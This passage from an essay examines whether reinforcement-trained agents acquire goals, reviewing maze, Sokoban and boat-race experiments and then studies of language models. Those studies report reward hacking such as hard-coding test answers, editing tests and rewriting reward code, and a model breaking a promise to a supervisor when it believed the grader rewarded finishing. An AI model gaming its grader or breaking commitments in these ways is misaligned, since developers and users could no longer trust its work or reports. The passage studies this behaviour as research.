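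Langosco and colleagues also used Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to make this distinction on example paths through a small grid. A path that led skilfully to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9 percent of coming from an agent, compared with about 7 percent for a path that got stuck after the starting position changed. As before, the higher figure depends on the list of possible goals, which here included every open square.

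Two of their other experiments concern what a policy pursues. In one, a policy learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without passing through the line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nobody had decided whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines, and the target in training was always both.

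In the other experiment, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the on-screen key icons that showed how many keys it had.

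An interpretationist might say that keys have gone from a means to a final end, as money can for a miser. A deflationist would say that the agent has a habit of approaching keys, which continues even though extra keys are no longer useful. The agent's attempts to collect the pictures of keys fit the deflationist's explanation better, because the pictures aren't keys and can't open chests. A representationalist would ask whether the network distinguishes a key in the maze from a picture of one.

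*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such effects on a larger scale, with over 100 training procedures and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each agent. It introduces a method that predicts an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training, and the predictions fit the results well. Predicting behaviour from the history of reinforcement fits the deflationist view, but it does not rule out that the agents have ends, since a person's upbringing might also predict what they will want.

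### The cheese and the corner

The same researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. They trained other versions with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger area at the top right.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these, whose cheese had been somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The group included Alex Turner. With the cheese elsewhere, this mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separate at some point, and tried to predict which the mouse would choose. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 percent of the time. A simple statistical model was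 right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances:

- from the cheese to the corner in a straight line;
- from the fork to the cheese in steps;
- from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was more steps from the fork or farther from it in a straight line. An efficient planner would care about the number of steps but have no reason to care about the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence is modest, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the predictive model's accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and the distance had no effect in several of the other networks.

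They then examined the network's activity about halfway through, which consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. Eleven of these channels had high activity at the place in the grid corresponding to the cheese's position. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

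Changing a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, was often enough to send the mouse towards a chosen part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The control was only partial. In small mazes, the average probability of a correct step on the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3 percent of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese's location in other ways.

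Another comparison showed a weaker effect than the researchers expected. Averaged over all positions in 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88 percent when it was the same. Replacing eleven other channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent, respectively. The eleven channels clearly affect the policy's actions more than the others do, but they seem to carry information besides the cheese's position.

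These edits mostly resemble changes in what the mouse believes. Moving the high activity elsewhere in the grid is like telling someone the cheese is there, and they will go only if they already want cheese. The researchers also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference usually made the mouse act as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding it didn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. If the difference measured how strongly the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have had some effect.

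The researchers also found something that may be closer to a desire for the corner. They opened a path to the top right corner of the maze and recorded how the network's activity changed. Adding this change to the network's activity in the original maze made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. They suspect the network stores some sort of priority for going there. But subtracting the change did not make the mouse less likely to go, which would be strange if the change were simply the strength of a desire.

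A deflationist can describe the mouse as having two competing habits, one triggered by nearby cheese and the other by the layout of the maze. These can't be habits of moving straight towards something, because the path to the cheese often leads away from it at first. An interpretationist can accept that the mouse has two ends whose strength depends on the situation, as people's ends often do. The edits most clearly support the representationalist, since they show that the network represents the cheese's position and acts on it. But the eleven channels provide neither the belief about actions nor the desire for the outcome that Heyes and Dickinson require.

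Researchers have since applied similar methods to robots. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) looks for the current goal inside a robot's policy and tries to edit it. But the robot gets its goal from an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether training by reward would have given it one.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues explored whether a network could learn to plan in such games by model-free training alone. Their network had a memory and ran several rounds of computation before each move, but it had no built-in model of the game. It played well and did better when given extra time before its first move,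 which suggested but did not prove that it was planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They mainly used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go.

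The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so they were decoding information the network had already computed. The probes' combined predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short path that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A network might contain a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. As a control, they made random changes of about the same size. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

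| Layer edited | Player's route, planned edit | Player's route, random edit | Box's route, planned edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely in their results, but the planned edits did better in every layer. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps. During training, the network began to benefit from this extra time at about the point when its plans became readable.

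Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans on much harder levels, using a probe that could predict pushes about 50 steps ahead. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the push as intended about half the time, or 82.5 percent of the time if the researchers counted any other direction that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. When they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed it. This is what one would expect if the network were using its plan to solve the puzzle, since a network that merely carried out stored moves would have continued with the poor plan.

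Extra time can also help distinguish a mistake from a preference. Six steps of waiting raised the network's success rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait, which could make the rest of the puzzle impossible. The early push was probably a mistake rather than a sign that the network cared more about placing one box quickly than about finishing, since it stopped making this push when it had more time.

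The latest work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of how the network makes its plans. In some channels, high activity at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes its last few steps, which lets another path take over. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, including where a box ends up after a push. Preventing these channels from retaining their earlier activity reduced the number of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for other channels. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately.

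These results refute the strongest deflationary claim, that model-free reward can strengthen only habits. A more modest deflationist, who holds only that habits are the default, can accept them. Interpretationists already had good reason to say that the network tries to solve its puzzles, but the experiments rule out a giant table of responses as the explanation. The results support representationalism most strongly, because the network represents a sequence of actions and some of their effects, and builds part of the sequence backwards from the targets, much as someone might plan a journey backwards from its destination.

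This still leaves some doubt about the network's ends. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and they tentatively conclude that the network doesn't compare complete plans and pick the best. It may instead improve a single plan using rules of thumb. It is also unclear whether its end is to put boxes on targets or to finish the puzzle, since it received a reward of 1 for each box on a target and another 10 for finishing. One could test this with levels where quickly placing three boxes prevents the fourth from ever reaching a target, provided the network has enough time to discover the problem.

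### Policies that go round in circles

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these circles and concluded that most of them give the network time to improve its plan.

Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was worse than usual, and the plan improved faster during circles than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also made the network stand still whenever it was about to circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the network then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. New networks trained with the option to stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving, often did so instead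 of circling.

Circling therefore has a function, because training preserved it for the extra time it gives the network. Taufeeque and colleagues call it deliberate, but a deflationist can say that an unfinished plan just triggers some harmless movement. An interpretationist could say that the network circles in order to think, and would correctly predict that waiting can replace circling. A representationalist would require the network to represent the extra time as a result of circling, and the experiments don't show that it does. The network also circles until time runs out after it has made a puzzle impossible to solve, when more planning can't help.

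This is probably the closest that experiments have come to testing the purpose of a loop, but these circles reduce reward instead of earning it. No study seems to have run this kind of test on a policy that loops to exploit its reward, as the CoastRunners boat did.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a tiny boat race around a square track with four arrow tiles. Entering a tile in the right direction earns 3 points and every step loses 1, so stepping on and off the same tile gains 1 point each time without any progress in the race. A policy trained on these points learns this exploit on its own. The paper instead trains ten policies to race properly, then gradually changes their parameters to search for exploiting policies. It studies the range of policies a network can reach and does not investigate whether an exploiting policy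 wants the tile, the points or neither, though such a policy would be a suitable subject for that question.

One could start by moving the arrows, but the policy might fail to follow them only because the board never changed during training. The coin and cheese experiments suggest that the same problem applies to the boat in the lagoon. If its targets always reappeared in the same places, the boat could hit them by relying on its position alone, so training may have taught it little about the targets themselves. Training on varied courses would reward tracking the targets, but it might produce a different policy from the one OpenAI observed.

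*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a machine version of outcome devaluation for agents trained by the consequences of their actions. Researchers would either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The second method requires an agent that understands language, which the boat did not. Since agents can solve such simple tasks in many ways, researchers would learn little from behaviour alone, so the proposal also relies on interventions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has already combined behavioural tests with probes in a language-model agent.

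## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement

Unlike a game-playing policy, a language model learns a great deal before reinforcement begins, because it is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then reward it for certain outputs, such as code that passes a set of tests, using scores from a program called the grader. The result is still a policy. It observes text, including the user's prompt, and its actions are the words it writes.

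A language model trained by reinforcement has a concept of reward before it receives any. One argument Turner made in 2022 was that agents would first come to pursue things other than reward, because early in training they wouldn't know what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument for language models. They may think about getting reward from the start, and reinforcement can then strengthen those thoughts.

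An experimenter can also tell a language model that an outcome has lost its value, whereas the frozen boat could not find out that target hits had stopped earning points. The model can also explain its choices, though the explanations may not be its real reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an exchange in which a model decided to follow users' preferences because it expected graders to reward that. Its answer would have looked the same if it had cared about users.

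### Unintended solutions and the reward signal

Language models often exploit their tasks, for example by writing out the expected answer to each test instead of a program that works. People call this "reward hacking", and some have asked Turner whether it refutes his claim that reward is not what trained agents aim at. He replies that the term covers both specification gaming, which is exploiting a task as the boat did, and reward optimization, in which a system tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his argument was not about.

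Turner's main evidence is a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks where the models could get reward without doing the task. The researchers then gave the models access to a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. Turner counts 8 trials out of 33,000, or about 1 in 4,000, in which a model rewrote that code. This is good evidence that such training rarely leads to tampering, but weaker evidence about what the models wanted, since a system could choose every action for the sake of reward and never touch the code. Turner accepts that there were no experimental data on that possibility.

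A model's own words don't settle it either. Turner lists four readings of a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X":

- It is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It is repeating the way people write about AI systems.
- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

Only the last conflicts with what he argued in 2022. He now considers it more likely than he did then, partly because models have read that clever AI systems chase reward and may act accordingly. But he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer, and he has said what published result would prove him wrong:

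1. Given a clear choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward, a system chooses reward more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
2. It does so because of standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that tell it to maximise reward.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the code or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

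The third condition makes the prediction easier to defend than the original claim. A system that met the first two conditions and never interfered with its reward would be a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition, but it would not contradict his prediction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most relevant result from 2026 is the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They wanted to know whether a model does what it thinks the grader rewards or what it thinks users and developers want. These usually coincide, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to pull them apart:

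1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. The basic measure, for some feature of the model's output, is

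gap = (rate when the grader prefers the feature) − (rate when the other party prefers it).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and in most cases the method correctly identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which had a slightly positive gap on three of four sets of tasks.

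They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement run that included no safety training. The features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so it was not just becoming more responsive to everyone.

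In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each column, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

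This resembles the rat experiment more closely than anything done with the game-playing policies. Nobody punished the late version for breaking promises. It learned from documents what the grader values and combined this with what it already knew about its task, much as the rats combined what they learned about the food with what they knew about the lever. A habit triggered by the task alone would have produced the same rate in both columns. The increase during the run also suggests that reinforcement contributed to this behavior, though this was one run of one model, and the trend was weaker on some of the coding tasks.

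Even so, the result doesn't meet Turner's conditions. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the task, so it isn't choosing reward over the completed task, and it doesn't interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal. A closer test would use documents in which the grader rewards leaving the task unfinished.

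They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the first model at least seems to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

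A representationalist will ask whether anything inside a model corresponds to the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Fable 5 has such a representation, and that pushing the model's activity away from it during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. If this is right, the model uses the representation in choosing what to do, but the result doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake.

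### Effort for preferred outcomes

Researchers also test language models for preferences by repeatedly asking them to choose between two outcomes. The choices are fairly consistent. A model that picks A over B and B over C will usually pick A over C. Some people have taken this as a sign that models have values much as humans do.

But people also work for what they want, so one group of researchers tested whether seven language models would too. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes to learn its preferences. Then they gave it writing tasks framed as a competition and told it that performing well would bring about a particular outcome, from either the top or the bottom third of its preferences. The tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models judged which of two texts was better,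 and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

No model wrote reliably better on any task for an outcome it preferred, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 human lives. Telling the models to try as hard as possible improved their work on all four tasks, so they were capable of doing better. The researchers also measured 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges favoured.

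| Change to the prompt | Features that moved in the favoured direction |
|---|---|
| Tells the model to make its best effort | 88.1% |
| Calls the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 66.1% |
| Offers a preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 52.5% |
| Offers a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.7% |

About half would move that way by chance. The last row shows that the models wrote worse for outcomes such as funding for bioweapons, which appeared in the same kind of prompt. This counts against the objection that the models ignored the other outcomes because they could tell that the competition was invented. But the worse writing may be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a sign that the models wished to prevent the outcome.

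A reader of the experiment cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that models' preferences do drive their behaviour. That paper asked models to rate their motivation before and after each task and compared the ratings with their performance and effort. One of the experimenters replied to the reader that a model's liking for a task may just be a prediction of how well it will do, and that their own experiment kept the task the same and varied only the outcome.

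The researchers conclude that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume these models have no desires. This conclusion goes further than their results. They tested outcomes that the models had picked from a list, and we have no particular reason to think that training ever rewarded the models for bringing those outcomes about. A model could be indifferent to the 1,000 lives and still want its code to pass its tests. The experiment does undermine the practice of inferring a model's ends from its stated preferences.

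### Tasks that come from the prompt

A model may also fall short on a task because it isn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing how well a model does with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

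Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and full use of its abilities would give 17. If its towers average 16, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. A less able model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the best result each model could achieve by testing the parts of a task separately. For example, they asked each model to find the height of one block, using measurements with random errors that it could repeat any number of times. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued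 without taking them.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, though the researchers tested them in spring 2025 and newer models have since replaced them. The models ranked similarly across tasks, as one would expect if the score reflects something general about each model. But a low score doesn't mean that a model has no ends, since training may have taught it to keep its answers short. Taking many measurements isn't necessarily a sign of care either, because some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same one.

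*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, to reach a goal square in mazes described in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

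When there was no door, GPT-OSS still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In the chest game, keys had been useful during training because opening chests was rewarded. But the researchers suspect that GPT-OSS associates keys with progress because of what it learned about games in training, which could have come from text alone.

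The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred but usually put the goal within two squares of its actual position. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 percent on average would have been correct in the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes may reflect a false belief about where things are. Some of this agreement is probably chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The evidence that the model uses this information is much weaker than it is for the Sokoban network. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points they tried, had no effect. Replacing it in every layer did change the model's moves, but doing that to the part of the text that describes the maze is much like showing the model another maze.

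Responding to the right information is not enough for having an end, either. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave two models a choice of six actions and varied the information in the prompt. Both chose correctly every time when the prompt contained only the relevant piece of information. When Jia replaced it with the corresponding piece from a different case, they were right less than 2 percent of the time, and one followed the substituted information in 95.8 percent of cases. Since that information included a code for the action, the models may just have been following an instruction. Jia states that the paper does not claim they are agents.

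An interpretationist has a good case that the maze-solving model, at least, has an end. "It is trying to reach the goal square" predicts its moves in many mazes, and a deflationist would need a long list of habits to predict them as well. But the goal came from the prompt, and the model would presumably have gone for the key if the prompt had asked for that. Reinforcement may have strengthened a general tendency to do whatever task a prompt sets, rather than a desire for any particular result. If reward had instilled an end, the model should pursue it under many different prompts, including some that ask for something else, and a copy of the model that never received the reward should not pursue it. Of the candidate ends considered here, the grader's approval comes closest to meeting these conditions.

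### Devaluation for a language agent

The devaluation test in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* is so far only a proposal. The psychiatric researchers Schulz and Scheuber suggest rewarding two identical copies of an agent for certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and the other for much longer. They would then devalue the outcome and present the cues to both copies again without feedback.

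If an agent keeps responding, there are at least two possible explanations, and Schulz and Scheuber suggest how to tell them apart:

| | Weak control by goals | Excessively strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores the devaluation | After short and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns what? | Poorly | Yes |
| Effect of silencing the link from cue to response | It still ignores the devaluation | It starts to take the devaluation into account |

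The last test requires researchers to find separate parts of the network for habits and goals, and such parts may not exist. It is also the most informative of the three, because a language model has been trained on text about habits and could use that knowledge to produce the expected behaviour in the other two.

The same worry applies to any claim that reward gave a language model an end. Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model from before the training with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the reward was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, but can use such descriptions in a separate task, the training did something that the description could not. They reviewed 43 studies that induced or measured psychological states in machines, and none of those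 on models trained on text included this control.

Existing figures on cheating show why telling a model something may not be a fair test of whether it has ends. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that a model exploited its task 80 percent of the time with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, 70 percent when asked not to reward hack, and 95 percent when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. A deflationist could say that training had strengthened a routine that instructions barely affect. But a model that wanted a high score more than it wanted to obey would behave the same way, because the instructions did not change the value of the score.

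To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to make the score worthless, for example by telling the model that nobody will record it. The model might not believe this, but training it on documents that say the score won't be recorded could solve that problem. Højmark and colleagues used such training to teach a model about the grader's preferences. If the model then stopped exploiting its tasks, it had probably been doing so for the score. If it continued, it might have a habit, or it might want to pass the tests even when nobody records the score.
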